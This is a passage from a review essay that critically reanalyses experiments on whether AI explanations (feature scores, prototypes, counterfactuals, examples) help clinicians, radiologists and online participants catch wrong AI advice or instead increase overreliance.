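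The baseline is less certain and can only be given as about 40%. The calculation gives 16.5 wrong recommendations accepted without explanations, but the count must be a whole number, so a response may be missing or the averages may contain a small error. The thesis also reports a standard deviation of 0.793 for accuracy in this condition. This is probably a typo for 0.493, which is the standard deviation of scores of 0 and 1 with an average of 0.598.

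### The evidence for overreliance

Naiseh concludes that explanations could introduce overreliance, since clinicians were more likely to follow recommendations that came with one. Lu repeats the warning in *Clinical decision support*, a short summary of the experiment. But this conclusion is based mainly on how often clinicians agreed with the recommendations overall, which also rises when people accept more correct advice.

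On average, adding an explanation led clinicians to accept about 16 more recommendations out of 82, and about 13 of these were correct. Their accuracy rose by 11 to 13 points. Because half of the advice was wrong, accuracy would not have improved if clinicians had simply become more willing to accept any recommendation.

Explanations seem to have greatly reduced underreliance in this experiment. Clinicians rejected about 40% of correct advice without an explanation, and 10% or less with one. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice, a rough indicator of trust calibration, grew from about 20 percentage points to between 41 and 46.

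Even so, the explanations did not reduce automation bias. Clinicians given explanations still accepted wrong recommendations almost half the time, somewhat more often than without explanations.

The observed rise of 6 to 9 percentage points could be due to chance. If the decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference between any one kind of explanation and none would be about 21 points in either direction, so the data would be compatible with a true rise of more than 25 points or a true fall of more than 10. The real margin is probably smaller, because the same people made both sets of decisions, but 41 wrong recommendations per condition are too few to show whether explanations increased overreliance.

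Naiseh suggests that clinicians relied on fast, intuitive thinking, and cites earlier research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. The near-identical agreement rates fit this idea, since they suggest that the content of the explanation mattered little. But if clinicians had responded only to the presence of an explanation, their acceptance of wrong advice should have risen about as much as their acceptance of correct advice. It rose only about a quarter as much, even though it had more room to rise.

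One possible reason is that the explanations contained useful clinical information. A clinician who reads that the system requires a platelet count of at least 75 is also reminded of a rule she can apply herself. The people who prepared the explanations knew which recommendations were correct, and they may have unintentionally made the reasons for these more convincing. With explanations from a real model, clinicians might find it harder to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

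The baseline may also have been unusually low. Eight of the ten recommendations came with an explanation, so clinicians might have rejected the other two as incomplete. In a hospital where no recommendations come with explanations, clinicians might follow more than half of them. A low baseline would explain some of the rise in agreement, but it would not easily explain why the rise was so much larger for correct advice.

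The experiment can't show how much of the overreliance came from the AI. Naiseh and colleagues did not include a condition in which clinicians worked without recommendations, or ask clinicians for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The clinicians might often have made the same mistakes alone on cases this difficult.

Finally, an AI that is wrong half the time is much worse than one a hospital would likely use. Clinicians who had used a usually accurate system for months might check it less and accept more than half of its mistakes. They would also see fewer mistakes, so these acceptance rates don't apply directly to a real clinic.

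### Preferences and behaviour

Clinicians' ratings differed much more between the kinds of explanation than their behavior did. After each case, Naiseh and colleagues collected trust ratings for understandability, reliability and technical competence, meaning whether the AI's recommendation rested on sound knowledge.

| Average rating | None | Local | Global | Counterfactual | Example-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
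| Understandability | 1.99 | 2.36 | 2.15 | 3.65 | 3.38 |
| Reliability | 2.65 | 2.89 | 2.54 | 2.95 | 2.80 |
| Technical competence | 2.89 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 2.89 |

Clinicians found counterfactual and example-based explanations significantly easier to understand than local and global ones. They also rated the AI's technical competence significantly higher with counterfactuals than in any other condition. The reliability ratings did not differ significantly.

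These results are somewhat less certain than the reported statistics imply. The degrees of freedom Naiseh reports would be right for 82 participants, which suggests that the analysis treated each clinician's two ratings per condition as if they came from different people. The differences in understandability are large enough to remain after correcting for this, but the advantage of counterfactuals in technical competence is less secure. The wording of the questions is also unclear, because the statements are about the AI in the main text but about the explanation in the appendix. The appendix wording would make little sense for cases that had no explanation.

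Clinicians rated global explanations lowest for reliability and technical competence, lower even than no explanation, yet they followed 71% of the recommendations that came with global explanations, slightly more than with any other kind. They rated counterfactual explanations highest on all three questions, but accepted only one fewer wrong recommendation with them than with global explanations.

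One clinician could see from the counterfactuals how the AI was reasoning about the case and concluded, "yes the AI is reasonable". But an AI's reasoning can look sensible even when it is wrong about the patient, so high ratings may not help. The average ratings also combine correct and wrong recommendations, so we can't tell from them whether clinicians trusted the AI less when it was wrong.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found a similar gap between opinions and behaviour. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses that other doctors had prescribed, some with an AI's suggestion, and some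 with an AI's suggestion and a list of the features that most influenced it. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely.

The two experiments had different results on whether explanations make advice more influential. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, the AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour on its own and 85 ml an hour with an explanation, compared with the doses doctors chose without advice. The researchers think the suggestion alone may have persuaded most of the doctors who were open to persuasion. Naiseh's clinicians rejected half of the unexplained recommendations, so explanations had far more chances to change their minds. There is no agreed correct dose for these sepsis patients, so the intensive-care experiment could measure influence but not overreliance.

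Even the ranking by preference may not hold for other systems. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, 39 nurses and physicians rated explanations of a real model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They rated feature attributions above counterfactuals, the reverse of Naiseh's result. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated their understanding of attributions at 0.88 and of counterfactuals at 0.67. They also reported that attributions increased their trust in the model more than counterfactuals did.

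The counterfactuals in that study were much more complicated than a statement about one platelet count. They changed three to five measurements at once, such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, and showed each as a line over time. The two studies used the same name for quite different-looking explanations, so clinicians may have been rating simplicity more than the counterfactual form. The nurses and physicians did not decide whether to accept right and wrong predictions, so the study can't show which kind of explanation would have helped them catch mistakes.

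### The interviews

Naiseh interviewed 16 of the clinicians afterwards about what helped and what hindered them. Several of their remarks also appear in the thesis's account of the think-aloud study, so the two sets of comments may not be independent evidence.

Some clinicians misread the feature weights in local and global explanations, even though they had been given a presentation and examples beforehand. One saw a blood test ranked as the most influential feature in a global explanation and wondered whether to screen prescriptions on that factor alone. Another saw the weight given to tumour size for one patient and worried that most decisions would depend on it, which treats a local explanation as if it were global. A third asked what it meant for a patient's age to have a 35% influence on the decision. One participant asked for a tutorial. Clinicians who don't understand what a weight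 means are unlikely to notice when it is a sign that the AI's recommendation may be wrong.

Counterfactuals were easier to read, but they described a change in one blood value without mentioning that the change might carry its own risk or require other values to change too. Clinicians considered this risky because the altered patient might be medically unrealistic. With example-based explanations, they wanted to know how the system had decided that two patients were similar, and one asked to choose the features for the comparison. Otherwise, a clinician could accept a recommendation because of a similarity that is irrelevant to the treatment.

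Lack of time was a more general complaint. One clinician said that staff are sometimes too busy to use the explanation to check the AI, and wanted a simple account of the patient's main issues, with more detail on request. Another asked whether they would have to look at all the factors for every decision. Many said they skipped explanations they could not interpret. This supports the idea that the effort of using explanations limits how much they can help, although we can't tell from interviews whether the people who skipped explanations accepted more wrong advice.

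Some clinicians asked for information that none of the four kinds of explanation provided, and that a clearer chart of feature weights would not provide either. One could not judge whether an explanation was right without knowing that it was up to date. Another said that staff receive emails about newly recognised treatments and wanted to be sure that the system had the same information. Others asked which medical sources lay behind an explanation and whether experts had checked it.

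## Experiments comparing local with global explanations

The clinicians in Naiseh's experiment accepted about half of the wrong recommendations whether the explanations were local or global, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. Several larger experiments have since compared the two.

### Faster and more accurate, but no less biased

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several forms of explanation in a simulated radiology task and a new version of Coloured Trails, a research game in which players use coloured chips to cross a board of coloured squares. Explanations did not reduce errors caused by relying too heavily on the system, and sometimes increased them. But people finished sooner with explanations and often made more accurate decisions, and they found the task equally demanding with or without them. Vered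 and colleagues judged the explanations beneficial overall, though the benefits depended heavily on context.

Accuracy can rise along with automation bias when the AI is usually right, because people can gain more from accepting extra correct advice than they lose by accepting extra wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People successfully overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these changes would improve accuracy with any AI that is right more than about a third of the time, although people became no better at spotting its errors.

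The explanations Vered and colleagues tested may have saved people time by making advice quicker to check, as a route drawn through a maze does, or by making people comfortable enough to check less. If people had checked just as carefully but faster, errors from overreliance would probably have fallen or stayed the same. The increases in some conditions therefore suggest that people checked less, but average completion times can't confirm this, since people may have saved most of the time on correct advice.

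### Boxes and prototypes on chest X-rays

Doctors reading chest X-rays also worked faster with local explanations. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises an experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues with 220 doctors. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training.

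Each doctor read eight X-rays with an assistant called ChestAId, which the experimenters described as about as good as an expert. The advice was simulated, and three radiologists prepared the explanations by hand. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for the other two, chosen at random for each doctor. For each X-ray, the doctor read a short clinical history and opened the image before seeing the advice, which they could accept, modify or reject.

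The local explanation was a standard one, a box drawn around the part of the image that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The "global" explanation was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease from another patient, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Such a prototype is closer to an example-based explanation, so the experiment is better evidence about how marking a location compares with showing a similar case than about local and global explanations in general.

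| | Local (box) | Global (prototype) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnosis overall (calculated) | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| Average time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The box group did clearly better than the prototype group when the advice was correct (p < 0.001). When the advice was wrong, both groups did about equally badly, and the small difference in favour of prototypes could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.39).

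A doctor who accepted every piece of advice without looking at the X-ray would have been right six times out of eight (75%). Doctors with boxes scored almost exactly that, and doctors with prototypes scored less. Much of the benefit of the box could therefore have come from doctors being more willing to follow an assistant that was usually right.

Some of it was probably real help, though. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of doctors with a box got the diagnosis right, against 46% of those with a prototype. For a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. For two other conditions there was little or no difference. A fracture is small on a chest X-ray, and a box shows the doctor where to look so she can see it for herself, while a prototype shows another patient's fracture, which doesn't help her find this one. Fok and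 Weld think explanations are useful when they allow this sort of checking.

The box seems much less useful on a normal X-ray. When the AI wrongly labelled one as pneumonia, 6 of 28 doctors with a box reached the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 with a prototype. But doctors with boxes did better when the AI mistook the rib fracture for a lung nodule (6 of 27 against 2 of 31), so these results don't show that a box generally makes healthy tissue look suspicious. Both comparisons have too few readings to be strong evidence.

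Even the combined result for wrong advice is imprecise, because it rests on 191 readings with boxes and 238 with prototypes. If the readings were independent, the margin of error on the 2.5-point difference would be about 8 points either way, so boxes could have made doctors up to about 11 points worse or 6 points better. The standard errors that Prinster and colleagues print beside these percentages are about 1 point but should be about 3. The calculation apparently divided by all 1,735 readings instead of those in each condition. This doesn't affect the significance tests, which come from a separate statistical model.

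The experiment also can't show how many of the mistakes were due to automation bias. About three quarters of final diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong, but a doctor can reject a wrong suggestion and still miss the right diagnosis. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, or with advice but no explanation. Both kinds of explanation may therefore have reduced overreliance compared with advice alone, or both may have increased it.

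### Does quick agreement mean less checking?

To look for a mechanism, Prinster and colleagues measured what they call simple trust, which is roughly how strongly a doctor's final diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the seconds she spent considering it. Quick agreement gives a high positive score and quick disagreement a strongly negative one. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with prototypes, whether the advice was correct or wrong. They describe this as "reliance without verification" and warn that local explanations could worsen overreliance.

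That interpretation claims somewhat more than the measure shows. The measure divides agreement by time, so if two doctors fully agree with the AI, which counts as 100, and one takes 20 seconds while the other takes 25, they score 5 and 4. The faster doctor may have checked less, or she may have had less to look at, since glancing at a marked spot takes less time than comparing two whole images. Among people who agree with the advice, any explanation that is quicker to take in will score higher, however carefully they check it.

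More worryingly, doctors spent hardly any longer on wrong advice than on correct advice, whichever explanation they saw. If they had often noticed that something was off, they would probably have slowed down. Radiologists did partly sense the difference, rating correct advice about 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to +4. For the other doctors, the difference was only 0.4 points. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how useful doctors found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Asking doctors which explanation they prefer would therefore have missed the effects on accuracy and speed.

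The AI also stated its confidence, which varied at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, boxes helped more than prototypes only at low confidence for radiologists and only at high confidence for the other doctors. Prinster and colleagues suggest that high-confidence boxes especially swayed the less expert doctors, while radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence prototypes. But the experimenters also drew tighter boxes and picked more typical prototypes when confidence was high, so the doctors may have been responding to the quality of the explanation rather than the stated confidence. The stated confidence was also unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so doctors could not use it to decide when to trust the AI. A real system with well-calibrated confidence might give different results.

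In one experiment, however, radiologists followed wrong AI advice less often when they saw local explanations. *AI can mislead radiologists*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, describes this work by Pesapane and colleagues, in which radiologists saw AI recommendations manipulated to be wrong. When the recommendation came first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases without an explanation and in 32 of 180 with a heatmap, which colours the areas of the image that mattered most to the model. When radiologists made their own reading first, heatmaps reduced harmful changes of mind from 61 to 31 of 180.

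This large reduction contradicts Prinster and colleagues less directly than it may seem, because Pesapane and colleagues compared a local explanation with none, while Prinster and colleagues compared it with a prototype. The heatmaps may also have been unusually revealing. If the manipulation changed the recommendation but left the heatmap showing the regions the model had actually used, the two would sometimes have conflicted, and a radiologist could have caught the error from that mismatch alone. In Prinster and colleagues' study, radiologists drew boxes to match the wrong advice, which removed that clue. A real model's mistakes probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

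### Loans and job applications

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025) pooled data from two earlier experiments by Cau and Spano, one with 146 people deciding on loan applications and one with 96 screening job candidates. The participants were online workers who received advice from real models, so both the mistakes and the explanations were genuine. The interface showed the AI's prediction, its confidence and one kind of explanation. Cau and Spano kept only people who had seen either local feature scores or what they call model-centric explanations, and left out conditions such as counterfactuals.

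The label "model-centric" meant something different in each task. In the hiring task it meant global explanations, which are rules or descriptions of how the model behaves overall. In the loan task it meant Anchors, a method that finds an if-then rule sufficient to determine the model's output for cases like the one at hand. Such a rule explains a single output, so the loan task compared two forms of local explanation. The hiring data have a different weakness, because they come from an experiment in which participants could request explanations, and some may have decided without opening one.

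When the AI was right, people made more correct decisions with feature scores than with model-centric explanations (p = 0.030). Cau and Spano's coefficients imply the following shares of correct decisions.

| | Local | Model-centric |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct and confident | 81% | 73% |
| AI correct but unsure | 59% | 49% |

The gain from local explanations works out at 8 to 9 points, slightly more than the "about 6%" in the paper's text. The AI's stated confidence had a larger effect, moving people by more than 20 points whichever explanation they had. People may find a single number easier to use than a chart of feature scores when deciding whether to trust an output.

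Cau and Spano tested whether the effect depended on need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They looked only at cases in which the AI was wrong and unsure. Local explanations seemed to reduce copying of the AI's advice among people who scored low on this measure and to increase it among people who scored high, but the interaction was only just significant (p = 0.041).

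This result would be important if it held up. If explanations failed mainly because reading them takes effort, people who enjoy thinking should benefit most. Cau and Spano suggest that such people may instead engage more deeply with the explanation and rationalise the AI's wrong answer. That would fit the idea that one-sided explanations persuade people by supplying reasons, and it would mean that getting people to read more closely could make them more likely to accept wrong answers.

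The evidence for this pattern is thin, however. The analysis rests on 133 decisions. The interaction has an odds ratio of 5.16, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 25, so the effect could be very large or close to zero. Neither half of the pattern is statistically significant on its own. The drop in copying among people low in need for cognition has a p-value of 0.10, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the rise among the others.

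It is also unclear why there were so few decisions. The eight loan cases were balanced for whether the AI was right, whether its confidence was high or low, and which outcome it predicted, so each person should have seen two cases in which it was wrong with low confidence. The loan task alone should therefore have produced 292 such decisions. Cau and Spano's results table refers to the "tails" of need for cognition, which suggests that they dropped people with middling scores, but their methods section describes a split at the median.

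The reported copying rates don't match the coefficients either. For someone in the hiring task, the coefficients give

$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad x=1.44-0.94L-0.74N+1.64LN$$

where $L$ is 1 for a local explanation and 0 for a model-centric one, and $N$ is 1 for high need for cognition and 0 for low. For a person low in need for cognition who sees a local explanation, $x$ is 0.50 and the probability of copying is 62%. The text puts it at 11%.

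| Need for cognition | Explanation | Copying rate in the text | Rate implied by the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Local | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Local | 24% | 80% |

One possible explanation is that the table leaves out a term for the task. Lowering $x$ by 2.4 throughout gives 28%, 13%, 15% and 27%, close to the rates in the text. If those are the rates for loans, people rarely copied the AI's low-confidence mistakes about loans but usually copied those about job candidates. The interaction has the same direction either way, but the two sets of rates give very different estimates of how common overreliance was.

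Cau and Spano call the analysis confirmatory, meaning that they fixed the hypotheses in advance. But they had already analysed both datasets for other papers and had found that need for cognition did not reduce overreliance in the hiring task. A new experiment would be a better test. It could also include cases where the AI is confident but wrong, which are probably the most dangerous in practice and are missing from the published result on copying.

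### Judging a whole model

A global explanation may be more useful to someone choosing a system than to someone checking one of its outputs. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to imagine that they ran a company and needed an AI to recognise handwritten digits. Of these, 96 judged models from accuracy figures alone. The other 100 also saw the output of Unsupervised DeepView, a method that combines a global and a local view of uncertainty.

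The global part is a map with one point for each image in the dataset, coloured by whether the method labels the model's output certain or uncertain. "Uncertain" can mean that the model has low confidence or that a small manipulation of the image could easily make it misclassify the image. The local part shows individual digits labelled as certain or uncertain. A viewer can check whether the labels make sense, since a badly scrawled 7 should be harder to classify than a neat one.

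As a baseline, both groups compared a model with 99% test accuracy and 80% validation accuracy to one with 95% and 90%. The first has probably memorised its examples and will do worse on new ones. People trusted the second model more, rating it 2.37 on average and the first 2.95 on a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust. The group with the maps then compared two models with identical accuracy figures. They trusted the one with fewer uncertain points and sensible labels (2.91) more than the one with more uncertain points and reversed labels (3.51).

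Newen and colleagues conclude that the method supports trust calibration. It does in a limited sense, since people trusted the better model more. But the better model had both the more reassuring map and the more sensible labels, so people could tell it was better from either. Of the 85 people who described what they had relied on, 36 mentioned the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 mentioned the individual digits and their labels. Relying on the number of points would mislead people about an overconfident model, which would show few uncertain points but make many mistakes, though checking the labels might reveal the problem.

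The maps did not make people more satisfied with the explanation, or more trusting of it, than accuracy figures did. If anything, they made people slightly more suspicious (p = 0.07), and several participants found the background colours confusing. Participants did not have to accept or reject individual outputs, so the experiment measured opinions about models, not automation bias. Someone who has correctly learned that a model is unreliable on messy handwriting still has to remember this when a messy digit comes up.

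### Correct advice, wrong advice and the size of the experiments

In the X-ray, loan and hiring data, local explanations helped more than the alternatives when the AI was right, by about 7 to 10 points. Naiseh's clinicians did not show this difference, but they had little room to improve because they accepted at least 90% of correct advice with every kind of explanation. None of these experiments found a clear overall difference between local and global explanations when the AI was wrong.

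This does not prove that the two types of explanation are equally bad at exposing errors. A realistic AI is right most of the time, so experiments that use one have few wrong recommendations to analyse. Suppose doctors reach the right diagnosis in 25% of wrong-advice cases with one explanation and 30% with another. An experiment would need about 1,250 wrong-advice readings per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if every reading were independent. Prinster and colleagues had about 200 per group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 12 points.

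A more basic reason not to judge global explanations yet is that the X-ray and prescription experiments did not test their main promise, which is that users will learn a system's weaknesses in advance and watch for them later. Both experiments presented the "global" explanation with individual recommendations, and so compared it with local explanations as a way to justify a single output. A fairer test would teach people how the system behaves, including where it tends to fail, and then check days or weeks later whether they catch more of those failures than people who were not taught this.

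## Experiments on counterfactual and example-based explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows the user an altered version of the current case, while an example-based explanation shows her a real past case. Comparing either one with the current case could help her catch a wrong output, but only if the difference between them is related to the mistake.

### What counterfactuals reveal and leave out

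A counterfactual draws attention to the alternative output as well as the recommendation. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) expected this to make people review advice more critically. They argue that feature scores and examples mostly provide information that confirms the output.

A counterfactual can also show that a decision was close. Suppose the system that screens chemotherapy prescriptions rejects two patients, and would have accepted either with a platelet count of 75. One patient has a count of 74 and the other 20. Models tend to make more mistakes near the boundary between two outputs, so the clinician has a reason to recheck the first rejection. But if the count of 20 is from last week and this morning's count is 110, the second rejection is wrong, and the counterfactual makes it look like an easy decision.

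In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) used counterfactuals to explain how confident a model was. In one of their examples, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earns less than $50,000, and the explanation is that its confidence would fall to 30.1% if the person were a manager. The researchers asked 180 online workers to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about. Overall, those who saw counterfactuals did better and trusted the model more than those who saw no explanation.

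This was an easy test of understanding, because the explanations showed how confidence changed with the same features that distinguished the three people. Participants could often read the answer from the explanation. They never had to accept or reject a prediction, so we can't tell whether the extra trust would have led them to follow incorrect predictions.

The main danger of counterfactuals is that they leave out so much of what affected the output. Suppose the system rejects a prescription because of a low platelet count and a poor kidney result, and correctly explains that a higher platelet count would have been enough for approval. The clinician confirms that the platelet count is correct and accepts the rejection. She doesn't check the kidney result because the explanation didn't mention it. But someone had entered that result wrongly, and correcting it would also have changed the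 output.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured how often people read too much into explanations. They showed four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts disease risk to 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In one counterfactual, a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. Participants judged one statement that they could check using the explanation and another that they could not, such as a claim about how important those two features were.

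Only 53% judged the first kind of statement correctly for counterfactuals, and only 39% recognised that the explanation did not show whether the second was true. The possible answers were "true", "false" and "cannot infer", so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Other explanations were easier to understand but even more misleading. For example, 68% of participants correctly understood a global ranking of features, but participants were significantly worse at recognising what it left out than what counterfactuals left out. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident in their answers than those who recognised its limits. Counterfactuals may therefore mislead people less often than explanations that seem simpler, though the experiment tested how people interpreted explanations, not whether they followed wrong advice.

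### Therapists and laypeople judging stroke exercises

The main result in favour of counterfactuals comes from Lee and Chew's experiment with seven therapists and ten students who had no experience of stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They rated how fully each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for instance by leaning to the side. They first rated each patient alone, then gave a final rating after seeing the AI's rating and an explanation.

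Every participant made eight assessments in each of two conditions. In the first, a chart compared the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three features that most influenced the model's rating. The second added written counterfactuals to the same chart, which stated how those features would have to change for the AI to give a different rating. The AI was a real model, but Lee and Chew selected cases so that it was wrong in five of the eight.

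Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21% compared with feature highlights alone. However, in their detailed counts, 21% is the fall in all wrong decisions, including rejections of correct advice. The counts give the following changes, based on five wrong and three correct recommendations per person in each condition.

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople | Everyone |
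|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 11 fewer of 35 (−31 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (−56 points) | 39 fewer of 85 (−46 points) |
| Correct advice accepted | 6 fewer of 21 (−29 points) | 4 fewer of 30 (−13 points) | 10 fewer of 51 (−20 points) |
| Right decisions overall | 5 more of 56 (+9 points) | 24 more of 80 (+30 points) | 29 more of 136 (+21 points) |

The fall in overreliance therefore looks much larger than the headline figure. Lee and Chew's text reports only the differences between acceptance rates, but a fall of 56 points means that laypeople must have accepted at least 56% of wrong advice with highlights alone and at most 44% with counterfactuals. For therapists, the fall of 31 points gives bounds of at least 31% and at most 69%, which are too loose to be of much use.

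The therapists became more sceptical of the AI but not much better at telling when it was wrong, since their acceptance of correct and wrong advice fell by almost the same amount. They made more right decisions mainly because most of the advice was wrong. Laypeople did seem to get better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

With a more accurate AI, the same changes in behaviour could do harm. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, and adding counterfactuals lowers acceptance of correct and wrong advice by 20 and 46 points, the change in team accuracy is

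$$-0.20\,p+0.46\,(1-p)$$

The net effect on team accuracy is positive only if the AI is right less than about 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, team accuracy would fall by about 13 points. People might behave differently with a better AI, but an experiment in which most advice is wrong will generally favour any explanation that makes people suspicious.

The large fall in overreliance is also hard to reconcile with another of Lee and Chew's results. They compared people's F1 scores, which measure accuracy by accounting for both missed cases and false alarms, before and after people saw wrong advice. Laypeople's scores fell by 18.0 points with highlights alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals, while therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points. Counterfactuals therefore reduced the drop by only about 4 points for laypeople and about 6 for therapists.

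For laypeople, the difference is 4 points on one measure and 56 on the other. That gap is probably too large to arise only because F1 scores and shares of right decisions are different measures. The most likely reason is that people already judged the cases in the counterfactual condition much better before they saw any advice, perhaps because those videos were easier. If so, most of the difference in acceptance came from the cases, not the explanations, and the before-and-after comparison is the better guide. It suggests that counterfactuals helped only a little.

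Nobody saw the AI's rating without an explanation, so it is unclear whether counterfactuals reduced overreliance below its usual level or only offset an increase caused by the feature highlights. Nobody saw counterfactuals alone either. People took an average of 75 seconds per decision with counterfactuals and 57 without them, so any extra material that slowed them down might have had a similar effect. With only 17 participants, a few unusual people could have changed the averages considerably.

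Participants rated their trust in the AI at 74 out of 100 with highlights alone and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating better calibrated, because the AI was right in only 37.5% of the cases. But the AI did much better on the full set of videos, with F1 scores of about 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation. A therapist who kept a trust level of 45 in the clinic would probably rely on the AI too little.

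### Mushrooms and house prices

A larger experiment found that feature scores, but not counterfactuals, helped people respond to the quality of the AI. De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, recruited 215 people online and analysed data from 211. Participants played a game in which an AI recommended which of 12 mushrooms were safe, and they decided whether to eat each one. They played once with a model that scored 96% in testing and once with one that scored 60%. Each person saw LIME feature scores, counterfactuals or no explanation, and learned after each mushroom whether their decision had been good.

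| Recommendations followed | Feature scores | Counterfactuals | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| Poor model | 75% | 81% | 84% |

People without explanations followed the good model and the poor one equally often, even though they could see how their decisions turned out. People given counterfactuals did almost the same. Only feature scores made a clear difference, raising agreement with the good model and lowering it with the poor one.

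De Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that the feature-score display also conveyed how uncertain the prediction was. If so, people may have responded more to the uncertainty than to the scores. Alternatively, the poor model may have given odd reasons, because the experimenters had reversed 30% of the labels in its training data. Odd reasons might be easier to spot in a chart of feature scores than in a list of altered mushrooms.

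The experiment measured total agreement, so it can't show directly whether people accepted wrong advice less often. The drop from 84% to 75% is about one recommendation out of 12, and people may have rejected a correct one. Still, anyone who generalises from Lee and Chew's 17 participants has to explain why counterfactuals made so little difference in this experiment.

People shown feature scores reported the most trust in the AI, even when the model was poor, but they followed the poor model least. De Brito Duarte and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause overreliance, but they base this partly on the trust ratings, which did not match what people did.

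The form of a counterfactual may also matter. A standard counterfactual describes a single altered case, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, for example that a house would have been worth €50,000 less if its living area had been 90 to 100 square metres. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared both types with feature scores and with no explanation among 236 online workers who estimated Dutch house prices.

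In the first part of the experiment, people saw the AI's estimate and any explanation before making their own estimate. Only those with interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than people without explanations, though those with single-case counterfactuals came close (p = 0.079). The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, but Röber and colleagues describe intervals as superior to the other two.

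In the second part, people predicted both the true price and the AI's estimate without help, and no group did significantly better than another. Interval counterfactuals therefore don't seem to have given people a much better mental model of the AI. They may have improved the earlier estimates just by leading people to stay closer to the AI's figure.

The third part supports this interpretation. For each of 30 houses, people chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals left it to the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations, but only when they could see all ten features of the house. When the experimenters hid three of the features, every group chose the AI most of the time and the difference disappeared.

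Delegating more was probably sensible here, since people tended to make larger errors than the AI. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy or test whether people could tell which houses it had priced badly. With a less accurate model, the same willingness to delegate could lead to overreliance.

### Loan applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, examined correct and wrong AI advice separately. They had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy, and each of four more groups saw this information plus one type of explanation, which was either examples, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. The interface showed an overall accuracy of 83%, but the AI was wrong about three of the eight loans.

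None of the explanations significantly improved overall accuracy at the strict threshold Cau and Spano had set in advance (p < 0.01), though counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015). After analysing correct and wrong advice separately, Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals made people rely more on correct predictions but might sometimes confuse people when the AI is right.

Their coefficients suggest a simpler interpretation. In the analysis of accuracy, the coefficient for counterfactuals is 0.87, and the additional term for cases where the AI is correct is −0.84. If the first number describes cases where the AI is wrong, as the wording implies, the effects on the log-odds of a right decision are

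$$\text{AI wrong: } 0.87 \qquad\qquad \text{AI correct: } 0.87-0.84=0.03$$

Counterfactuals would then have made almost no difference when the AI was correct, but would have multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when it was wrong. Someone who would otherwise decide correctly on 40% of the loans the AI got wrong would decide correctly on about 61% of them. This is the desired pattern, because people would reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

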